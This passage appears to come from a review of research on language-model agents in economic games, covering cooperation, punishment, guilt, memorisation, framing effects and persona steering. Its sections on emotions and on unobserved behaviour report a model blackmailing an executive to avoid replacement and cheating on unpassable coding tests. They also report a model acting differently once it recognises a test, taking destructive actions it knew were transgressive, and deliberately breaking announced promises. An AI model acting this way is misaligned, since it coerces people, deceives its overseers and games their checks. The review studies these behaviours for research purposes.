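Small groups protect cooperators partly by chance. If half the users choose the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of four will contain only those users, and they will do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only those users. Cooperation also collapses in large groups partly because contributors get less back. The public goods game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who gives 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

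The results depend on β, which measures how strongly users favor higher payoffs. In the public goods game with groups of four, the share of users with collective strategies was 53% when β was 0.25 and 18% when β was 4. In the shared-resource game, that share fell from 61% to 12% over the same range, but welfare rose from 83% to 94%. Most users had moved to selfish Gemini strategies, which still managed the resource well in small groups.

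The February version tested a different set of models and reported that newer ones tended to produce worse outcomes when users asked for exploitation. Some of that difference comes from how closely the models follow instructions. Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same strategies whether the instruction was collective or exploitative, so exploitative users could do less damage with it. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction so closely that groups of exploitative users earned the minimum.

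Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why cooperation survives in one kind of tournament and collapses in the other. Group size is a likely reason, since Willis and colleagues' small groups did much better under the same copying rule. Agents in both tournaments play fixed strategies, so neither tournament shows what would happen if the agents could adapt during a game or, as some developers intend, learn to resist exploitation.

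### Can punishers take over a population?

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in 1992 that cooperation can last in sizeable groups if some members punish both defectors and those who fail to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this with eight agents built on Llama 3 70B. In groups of four, each agent chose a budget or premium restaurant meal and the group split the bill equally, so anyone who ordered the premium meal passed part of its cost to the others.

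Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy. Moralists ordered the budget meal and punished both defectors and non-punishers. Cooperator-punishers punished only defectors, and easy-going cooperators punished nobody. Reluctant cooperators ordered the premium meal until someone punished them, then cooperated from then on. After each meal, agents compared earnings and copied one another using the same formula as the users in Willis and colleagues' study, with β set to 1.

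The result depended on how much punishment reduced the payoffs of the punisher and the target. When each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 or 6, moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced the reluctant cooperators. This happened whether two or three of the eight agents were reluctant cooperators at the start. But the team ran each condition only once, for ten meals, and included no strategy that keeps defecting after punishment, which would have been harder to displace.

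The agents followed their assigned strategies without error, as a conventional program could have, so these runs provide little evidence about whether Llama is inclined to punish. The model had more influence when the team let it decide the costs of punishment. Reluctant cooperators then came to dominate from both starting mixes, in one case by the second meal, apparently because the penalties the model chose were too small to make defection unprofitable.

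## Do agents have anything that works like guilt, shame or anger?

Guilt can keep the plumber in the tax example honest even when nobody is watching. Shame makes exposure painful, so it restrains her only if she might be found out.

After a breach, an ashamed person often hides, while a guilty one tends to make amends. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) links guilt to apologizing, accepting punishment and making sacrifices to repair the harm. People feel anger at others' breaches, and in Fehr and Gächter's experiments this anger made the threat of punishment credible.

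### The price of disappointing someone

Economists model guilt as a dislike of giving others less than they expected. Suppose a trustee holds 150 points and believes that the investor expects E points back. If she returns r points, her utility is

U = 150 − r − g · max(E − r, 0),

where g is what she loses for each point by which the investor receives less than expected. While r is below E, returning one more point costs her 1 and spares her g. She therefore returns the whole expected sum if g is above 1 and nothing if g is below 1. With E at 55, for example, returning 55 leaves her with 95, and returning nothing leaves her with 150 − 55g, which is less than 95 only if g exceeds 1.

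The formula has no term for the chance of being caught, which a simple model of shame needs. If exposure would feel as bad to her as losing s points, and happens with probability p, her expected loss from keeping the 55 points is p × s. When s is 100, she gives them up only if p is at least 55%, and when p is zero, she keeps them however large s is.

A promise can strengthen guilt by raising the other person's expectations (E). In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let trustees send a message before the investor decided whether to trust them. Promises made investors more willing to trust and trustees more likely to repay. An investor who received nothing could not tell whether the trustee had cheated or been unlucky, so fear of exposure is a poor explanation. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that trustees repaid because they knew their promises had raised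 investors' hopes. Christoph Vanberg challenged this in 2008 by switching some partners after the messages. People tended to keep their own promises but not those that someone else had made to their new partner, even though that partner's hopes were just as high, so they may simply dislike breaking their word.

The difference matters for agents because a customer may expect nothing from a machine. An agent that only avoided disappointing people would then have little reason to keep its promises to her, while one that disliked breaking its word would still keep them.

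### Writing about guilt, acting on it and feeling it

A model may write that it is sorry. It may also have an internal state that changes its choices much as guilt changes a person's, and it may feel something. People often treat these as the same, but none implies the others. Only an internal state that changes the agent's choices bears directly on whether an institution can rely on it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies can assign obligations and sanctions to AI agents without settling whether they are conscious. Its precedent is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused. But guilt is useful to an institution only if it restrains the agent itself, whereas seizing a ship works by taking property from its owners and would work equally well on an agent with no dispositions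 at all.

### Reported anger and punishment

The largest study of anger in agents is *Outraged AI*, which compared 4,068 model agents with 1,017 people. A dictator divided 30 points with someone else. An observer with 10 points could then give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to wipe out the dictator's earnings. Observers rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was before and after deciding, on scales from −100 to 100. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or earlier.

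After unfair splits, the models reported emotions 19 to 48 points more negative than people did, and they punished more often. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the dictator kept 16 points instead of 15, then hardly rose with greater unfairness, and the models responded less to price than people did. More negative emotions went with more punishment, and this link was much stronger in o3-mini (a correlation of −0.73 between emotion rating and punishment) than in people (−0.19), but almost absent in GPT-3.5.

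A second experiment left out the first question about emotion. Both people and models punished less when they weren't asked how they felt, and the difference was larger in three of the four models than in people. The study presents this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. However, the experiment changed what the models wrote, not an internal state. A model that has just rated its emotion at −80 has that number in its text when it decides, and punishing the dictator is consistent with that rating. People who solved a maths problem on the same grid punished less than those who reported an emotion, so in people the effect does not come merely from entering two numbers. That comparison still can't show whether a model is responding to an emotion or to its own emotional words.

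### Changing an emotion inside the model

Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the model's internal computations directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, over the stories for each emotion. From each result they subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern, or vector, for each one. Adding a vector to the activations while the model works strengthens that emotion concept and subtracting it weakens the concept, a technique called steering.

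In one test, the model managed a company's email under the name Alex. It learned from the messages that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Slightly strengthening "desperate" raised this to 72%, and weakening "calm" by the same amount raised it to 66%. Weakening "desperate" or strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. Even without steering, versions of the scenario that activated "desperate" more strongly tended to produce more blackmail.

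Anger had a less regular effect. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then wrote confidently and with few moral reservations. Of these tests, this came closest to removing a conscience, although nervousness about consequences is not guilt.

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Raising the "desperate" setting from its weakest to its strongest level increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated with this setting raised, but its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. So an emotion-like state can change an agent's behavior without producing emotional language, and a firm that monitors only its agent's words could miss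 it. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

Sonnet 4.5 also has a "guilty" vector, which became active when a user confessed to forgetting her mother's birthday. It makes "guilt" and "conscience" more likely, but also "shame" and "blamed", so it mixes guilt with shame, which an institution needs to tell apart. The team's detailed accounts of blackmail and cheating cover desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, but not guilt.

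The vectors also differ from a lasting human mood because they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. The model can use information about an earlier breach while a record of it remains in the text it is processing. A person may feel guilty for years, but an agent that starts a new task without that record has no information that would lead it to make amends.

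It is unclear how far these findings extend to other models. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that steering emotions in small models sometimes shifted their play in the direction expected of people. Qwen 2.5 models matched people fairly well, while the changes in Gemma's choices had little relation to the human direction.

Steering a trait can also affect one kind of wrongdoing without affecting another. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), strengthening antisocial traits increased a model's exploitation and aggression on a questionnaire, but its answers about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at the lowest possible score. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, however, the same steering made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, so it did not reject deceit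 in every case.

### Promises to other agents

Promise-keeping is the closest behavioural test of guilt. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what each player in a one-shot game, including the model itself, had publicly announced it would do. The models then chose in private. On average, they departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. For most models, the reasoning behind these departures usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

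However, the experimenters had written the announcements, and a person would feel little guilt about breaking a promise someone else made in her name. The team argues that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too. Its follow-up paper, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested this with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote private plans, made their own public announcements, acted, and then saw what the others had done.

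How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Opus 4.6 never broke one when the group's reward depended on the lowest effort any member made, but it broke 62% when one member had to make a sacrifice for the rest. GPT-5.2's rates ranged from 15% to 97%, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. Where breaches were most common, over 90% of them were already in the agent's private plan, so in those cases the agent had not changed its mind after making the announcement. The written plan may still not reveal what caused the choice.

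The guilt-aversion model helps explain which of these breaches should cause guilt. When the agents split a restaurant bill, Llama broke its word 98% of the time by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one. This left everyone better off than the announcements implied, so nobody was let down. GPT-5.2 broke its word almost as often, but by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one. Its agents rated their trust in one another at about 1 out of 5 throughout, so after the first round they probably expected nothing better. In this model, breaking a promise that nobody believes causes no guilt, though an agent that disliked breaking its word would still keep the promise.

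The first round is therefore the most informative, and the agents' behavior in it does not look like guilt. Claude's agents all broke their announcements about the restaurant in round one, but only 6% did so in round two and 12 to 28% after that. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude also broke nearly every announcement at first and kept most of them by the end. Guilt should restrain an agent before it sees the consequences of lying, but these agents became more honest only afterward, as a selfish player might if lying had led to a low payoff.

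When the team mixed models, some treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, which produced gaps in earnings that lasted all ten rounds. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) reports a similar danger in simulations, where guilt did not spread when players felt it regardless of whether their partners did, because partners without guilt exploited them.

### Apologies and compensation

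Guilt should lead to repair after a breach. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested this in *From Apology to Action* (2026), using a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalty points. In the standard version, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 6 each, and a lone defector gets none while the cooperator gets 10. The experimenters told two copies of a model how the last round had gone. Each copy could apologise in up to 30 words, and both saw the messages before choosing their next moves.

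When the agents also had a record of an earlier round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised over 95 percentage points more often after exploiting their partner than after being exploited. The gap was only 14 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and Mistral Large 3 apologised slightly more often after being exploited. Without that record, both the exploited and the exploiting copies of Mistral apologised in all 30 trials, then defected every time.

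In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had just exploited its partner. The last two columns include only trials in which the agent took on points.

| | Paid compensation | Average payment | Payer then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
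| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

In evolutionary models, apologies sustain cooperation only if they reduce the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake. Otherwise a cheat can apologise and defect again in every round. Compensation should therefore have been a better sign of cooperation than words, but Claude showed the opposite pattern. Both copies cooperated more often when the offender apologised without paying (56% of trials) than when it paid compensation. GPT-5.5's payments look most like human repair. But Ufeoshi and colleagues did not assign the payments at random, and GPT-5.5 failed to pay only once, so there is almost nothing to compare them with. The payments also had no effect on any later score.

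A dislike of being ahead, rather than guilt, could explain some of the payments. An exploiter has no penalty and its victim has a penalty of 10, so a transfer of 5 makes them equal. Gemini paid 5 on average. Only Mistral paid after mutual defection, when the penalties were already equal. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude apologised but paid nothing, although each had just defected.

Some of the mismatches between words and actions may come from confusion rather than bad faith. The moves had neutral labels, and one Claude agent apologised for cooperating, then proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn against treating such exchanges as evidence of deliberate deception.

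### When nobody is watching

Researchers have tested guilt and shame in agents much less than fairness or reciprocity. A direct test could reuse Charness and Dufwenberg's game, varying how much the agent thinks the investor expects and whether the investor will learn what the agent did. An agent with something like guilt should repay more when it thinks the investor expects more, even if its choice stays secret, while one with something like shame should repay more when the investor will find out. The promise experiments did not compare secret choices with exposed ones in this way.

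Evidence from outside the games suggests that a model can recognise a breach and still commit it. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card, a safety report published with a new model, that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. In people, such awareness often leads to guilt. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes guilt and shame features that were active during a problematic workaround involving files. If that summary is accurate, something resembling guilt was present but did not prevent the breach.

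It is also harder to test how models behave when unobserved than how people do, because a capable model may suspect that any temptation is a test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to run the blackmail scenario on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The final version's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it believed nobody was checking.

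## Are the results memorised, and do they survive rewording?

A model that can recognise an invented blackmail plot as a test should easily recognise the ultimatum game. Economists have run that game for over forty years, and it appears in papers, textbooks, exam answers and online tutorials. A model that makes a fair offer may therefore be repeating what it memorised in training, and researchers can distinguish this from a disposition to be fair only by changing the payoffs or the description.

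Teo argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) that a model answers a famous game by retrieving and recombining text about it rather than by working out the answer from the payoffs. On this account, the model would have to calculate in an unfamiliar game, and the limits of its calculation would show. One way to test this is to change a famous game so that the well-known answer is no longer the best one.

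### The dispute over the naming game

Much of the argument about contamination concerns the naming game, in which a program pairs players at random and each picks a name from a list. In one version for agents, both players gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. No player sees what the rest of the population is choosing. In May 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and two colleagues reported that populations of Llama and Claude agents nevertheless settled on a single name, which they described as a convention that had emerged without central direction.

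Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. First, after a match, the program cut each agent's stock of names to the one that had just worked, which made later matches on that name more likely whatever the model did. The second and more serious objection was that the models' training data may already have covered how such games end. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the instructions ten times each and asked what the setup resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would turn out. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that the whole group would converge.

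Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can tell agents that are forming a convention from agents that are reproducing what they have read about conventions. Disguising the names would not help, because the structure of the payoffs would still reveal which game it is. Inventing a new game might help, but then there would be no human results to compare with. In an abstract posted in May 2025, Barrie and Törnberg go further and claim that leakage explains the results better. Their interviews with the models cannot support that claim, because a player may know how a game usually ends without using that knowledge to choose.

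*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name to pick, because every name earns the same reward. All the models questioned also treated the game as having one opponent, not a population. They recommended sticking to the first successful name, which would make it harder for the whole group to agree, because different pairs start with different names. Two other results would not occur if agents were reciting a script in which everyone converges. A small minority of agents committed to another name could overturn an established convention, and one population of Llama 3.1 70B agents switched names without any such pressure.

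The reply is persuasive about these reversals but less so about convergence itself, because copies of one model may favour the same names. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues checked agents individually for such preferences, and report that populations favoured some names even when individual agents did not.

Bin Tareaf tested this with 24 agents and a list of ten names in SILICA, the benchmark that also supplied the earlier punishment results. Six of the twelve models had a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five whose records survived, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name, which could have produced the matches that Bin Tareaf at first took for recall. After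 Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent and made the replacement random, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on a favourite name, and in far fewer interactions than the roughly 2,076 needed in a standard simulation of players with no favourites. So the agents adjusted to one another, but their shared preferences made agreement much faster.

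Asking a model whether it knows a game is a poor test of contamination. Bin Tareaf asked each model this outside the game, and the answers did not predict how it played. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a case where a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words picked up "strategy" and the Chinese for "some players" as the model reasoned. The model seems to have recognised an economic game, but in the same round it correctly suspected that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat, then rejected the idea and defected.

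### Where agents start and where they end up

SILICA compares agents' behaviour with published human results in five settings: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a set of bargaining and trust games, the naming game, and a game in which players request between 11 and 20 points.

A conventional significance test checks for a detectable difference between models and people, so a noisy experiment can seem to show a match. Bin Tareaf instead set a margin for each result in advance, and counted a model as matching people only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within that margin. For ultimatum offers, the margin was 5 percentage points either side of the human average of 40%, so the interval for the model's average offer had to lie between 35% and 45%.

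| | Human benchmark | Margin (points) | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% | ±10 | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 15% | ±10 | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | ±5 | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | ±5 | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 20–50% | within range | 0 of 12 |

The eight matches in the first row are weaker evidence than they appear. Two of the models contributed exactly half their points in every run, and a model could easily choose half without considering anyone else. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, contributed exactly 40%, which was only just within the margin for a match.

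People's contributions then fall, but seven of the eleven models ended the game contributing more than they had at the start, three ended where they began, and only one declined. Under the same rules, contributions from a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7%. The decline is the human experiment's best-known result, so the models' behaviour counts against the view that agents replay the experiment from memory, unless they recall only its opening.

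Larger models did not consistently behave more like people. In the 11-to-20 request game, a player receives the number of points she requests, plus 20 more if she requests exactly one point less than her opponent. Qwen3 models' choices in this game moved steadily closer to people's as the models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters. But over the same range, their contributions in the last round of the public goods game fell from everything to nothing, while people contributed an amount in between.

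### An offer of 37 points

In SILICA's altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now refuse any offer below 40, while one that has memorised how people play will refuse only offers below about a third of the total. Their choices therefore differ only on offers between 30 and 40. If both are offered 37, the first refuses and ends up with 3 more points than the second, which accepts.

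Bin Tareaf first had each model respond to offers from copies of itself, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. A later version therefore presented nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each, under both the ordinary and the altered payoffs.

Under the altered payoffs, refusing earned 40 points, and only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, switched from refusing to accepting at the right offer. It is a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and the only one with reasoning training. It refused offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B looked most like a model relying on memory. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but under the altered payoffs it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 fewer points than refusing. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even 10 points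 when refusing would have earned 40. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10 under the altered payoffs, even though they made refusing more attractive.

Two more models raised their thresholds, Qwen3-14B from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf counts both as moving only part of the way. That seems too strict for Qwen2.5-7B, since a threshold of 40 fits the new payoffs. It may also be too strict for Qwen3-14B, because the test counts the answer that earns the most points as correct, and a fair-minded responder wants something other than the most points.

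Suppose that a refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing. The responder then finishes 40 points ahead, so in Fehr and Schmidt's function refusing is worth 40 − 40b. Accepting an offer of s is worth s − a(100 − 2s), as before. She accepts if

s ≥ (100a + 40(1 − b)) / (1 + 2a).

If a and b are both 0.5, near the human estimates that Cook and colleagues cite, her threshold is 25 in the ordinary game and 35 in the altered one. She would accept 37 without having memorised anything, and Qwen3-14B's rise from 25 to 33 is about what the function predicts. When a model's threshold has moved between the two games, accepting 37 is therefore weak evidence of recall. But for any b below 1, the function never predicts that the threshold will fall when refusing pays more.

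An altered prisoner's dilemma gives cleaner evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the last rounds, even though defecting lowered its score. Defecting at the end is the textbook move in the ordinary game. Three of ten models showed the same pattern.

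Newer commercial models may do better. The three reasoning models in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, where cooperating also always pays, never defected.

### The order of two options

An agent can follow the payoffs and still be sensitive to how they are presented. SILICA includes versions that give agents the same information in another form, for example with the history written as a story instead of a table. These changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Versions that changed the content, such as by relabelling the two actions as acting fairly and exploiting, did so in 56 of 111. Agents were therefore sensitive mostly to content, but each reworded version had only ten runs, so the tests could miss smaller effects.

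Some of the eight effects were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Qwen3-14B was far more cooperative than people with the original order, but within the human range with the reversed one. Writing an agent's short character description as a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from forming conventions at all.

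Larger commercial models can be just as fragile. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and wrote this instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. That is more than the 70-point gap between the least and most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

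Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Always defecting against such a partner earns 2 points more per round than always cooperating, so the format alone took the model from almost always cooperating to almost always defecting. One possible reason is that either choice can be consistent with "maximise your payoff" in a repeated game, so small cues can determine which one the model makes. The format of the game's history mattered much less, usually changing the cooperation rate by under 10 percentage points.

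### From one description to another

An operator cannot test every way a customer might describe a deal, so it needs to know whether an agent's conduct under some descriptions predicts its conduct under others. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, compare this to an incomplete contract, in which the employer relies on the worker to fill the gaps sensibly. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven one-shot games, keeping the rules and payoffs fixed. For each language model, they used some of the descriptions to fit a regression that predicted its choices from the numbers in the game, such as the size of the pot. They then applied this regression to a held-back description and compared it with one fitted directly to that description. The two regressions should agree if only the numbers affect the model's choices.

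Dong and colleagues measure disagreement by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.5, the rate at which predicted and actual choices pass a yes-or-no check can differ by up to 50 percentage points between the two regressions. Across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models, the average distance was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.2 for number-guessing and for small games with an explicit payoff table. Behaviour carried over worst in the games that researchers use to measure social dispositions, with averages of 0.46 for public goods, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for both the dictator and trust games.

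These distances describe a worst case, and a small but consistent difference in predictions can produce a large distance. Another of Dong and colleagues' results is more reassuring. When a regression already includes the numbers, adding which description was used explains, on average, only another 7.6% of the variation in choices, or 3.4% when the model reasons first. Some descriptions may also bring in different norms, much as Cook and colleagues' currency trade did. A person might give more to a colleague than to a stranger identified by a number, and Dong and colleagues did not test their 40 descriptions on people.

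Asking the models to reason first lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326 but raised it in the ultimatum game, perhaps because the models' reasoning there builds on whatever the description suggests about fairness. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best of the other models, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on lotteries, number-guessing and the small table games, so its results don't cover sharing or trust.

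Even how researchers collect answers can change a result. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on five kinds of decision, including dictator gifts and ultimatum offers. When the models chose from a list of 21 amounts instead of writing their own, their answers changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Because each condition had 100 runs and the models' answers barely varied between runs, even a small shift is statistically significant, so the count shows how often the format changed the answers but not by how much.

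Wang and colleagues also had the models divide points between themselves and someone else 25 times, at varying exchange rates. They scored how consistent the choices were with a single set of preferences, with 1 for perfect consistency. Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.76 when it received all 25 questions in one prompt instead of one at a time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 0.99 in both formats. Twelve published studies they reviewed differed widely in these design choices, so two papers may disagree about a model's generosity only because they used different answer formats. Wang and colleagues recommend open answers, one question at a time, and no assigned character unless the research needs one.

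### When a memorised answer is good enough

Most of the evidence on altered payoffs comes from SILICA, a single-author study of small models. Its only reasoning-trained model completed just part of the programme. The human benchmarks also come mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel. The findings on format are better supported, because Ye and colleagues independently obtained similar ones with commercial models.

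Ye and colleagues accept that people respond to framing too, but reply that researchers in other fields routinely check for it, while those studying agents mostly do not. The best-known human effects also involve a change in the situation, as when players in the dictator game give less because nobody can see their choice. A bulleted list does not change the situation, so a swing of 76 points is much harder to defend as good judgement.

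Recall is not always a defect in an agent. People learn much of their fairness from others and apply it without calculation. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students play closer to textbook predictions than other people do. If an agent splits a bill evenly because its training text contains many even splits, the other diners can rely on it to do so as long as the situation resembles those in the text.

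A memorised answer causes problems when the stakes change, because the agent's answer stays the same. Suppose an agent with a memorised threshold of a third is selling a machine, and a second buyer has already offered 40. The agent will still sell to the first buyer for 37, and a buyer who has discovered the threshold can get that bargain every time. Fines and subsidies also fail with such an agent, because they work by changing the payoff from each choice.

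Sensitivity to layout creates a different way to exploit an agent. In many markets, one side writes the form that the other side's agent reads, so it could list the options in whichever order gets the better response. An operator can measure how much the order affects its agent by running it on the real forms with the options reversed.

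## How far can an instruction change an agent's social preferences?

Employers have to work with the dispositions their employees already have. A sales manager can pay a bonus for hard bargaining, but she can't remove a salesman's guilt about cheating a customer. An agent's operator has more control over its dispositions. In Willis and colleagues' tournaments, an aggressive instruction was enough to make a model write exploitative strategies, and in Ye and colleagues' games, a bulleted list unintentionally changed how much the models cooperated.

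An operator has four main ways to change an agent on purpose. It can give the model a persona, a description of who the agent is or what it values. It can write a longer system prompt, which may include a persona. It can steer the model's activations if it has access to the model's internals. It can also fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters through further training. Users of commercial models can usually do only the first two, though some developers offer fine-tuning.

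### Personas set broad priorities

Early results with personas were discouraging. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) gave models human-like identities and had them play dictator games. The identities did not make the models give the way people do, and their effects varied across models and prompts with no clear pattern.

Newer models respond more predictably to personas that describe priorities. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave 24 such personas to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each agent played a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about a shared resource. Its partner was a script whose strategy the prompt disclosed. The team assumed that an agent ranks outcomes by

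U = m[(1 − w)X + wY] − e|X − Y| + vE,

where X is the agent's earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, e and v cover money, inequality and the environment, and w is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The team estimated these weights from the agents' choices, allowing for short-sighted planning and random error, and compared them with the weights each persona was meant to produce.

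Intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Personas meant to ignore the partner's earnings produced an average w of 0.05, and those meant to care only about the partner's earnings produced 0.93. Finer differences disappeared, with intended m values of 1/3 and 1/2 producing estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

Choices may be weak evidence of exact weights. Suppose, ignoring e and v, that each point contributed returns 0.6 points to each player. For each point it contributes, the agent loses 0.4 points and its partner gains 0.6, so the agent contributes if 0.6w ≥ 0.4(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.4. An agent with a w of 0.5 and an agent with a w of 1 will therefore both contribute everything.

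A persona could also work well in one game and poorly in another. Agents meant to care only about the environment had an average v of 0.88 in the public goods game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each persona, so their results don't show how much a paraphrase would change.

With no persona, all three models seemed to give the partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in their answers to simple dictator-style allocation questions. In the games, they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight. An operator that screened a model with these questions could therefore deploy a much more selfish agent than it expected.

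### System prompts written for something else

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary system prompts affect giving. Eight models divided 10 dollars under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts attributed to the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The team worded the task in ten neutral ways to reduce the influence of any one phrasing, and ran each version ten times.

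Most models usually split the money equally, whatever the prompt. The short prompts changed little, except in Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect. Claude's prompt changed little in any model. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout. Llama 3 is harder to classify because Einwiller and colleagues list it both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.

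The companies' prompts were for general-purpose chatbots, so an operator can apparently change an agent's generosity without intending to. The study provides less evidence about deliberate changes, since none of the prompts asked for selfishness. The models are also small or old. Each one converted its own free-text answers into the figures that the team analysed, so some conversion errors may differ by model.

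### Steering compared with prompting

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with two kinds of steering in Llama 3.3 70B. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features people can label, such as an attitude to risk. The second uses a probe, a simple formula trained on labelled examples to detect a trait in the activations, and adds the probe's learned direction to them.

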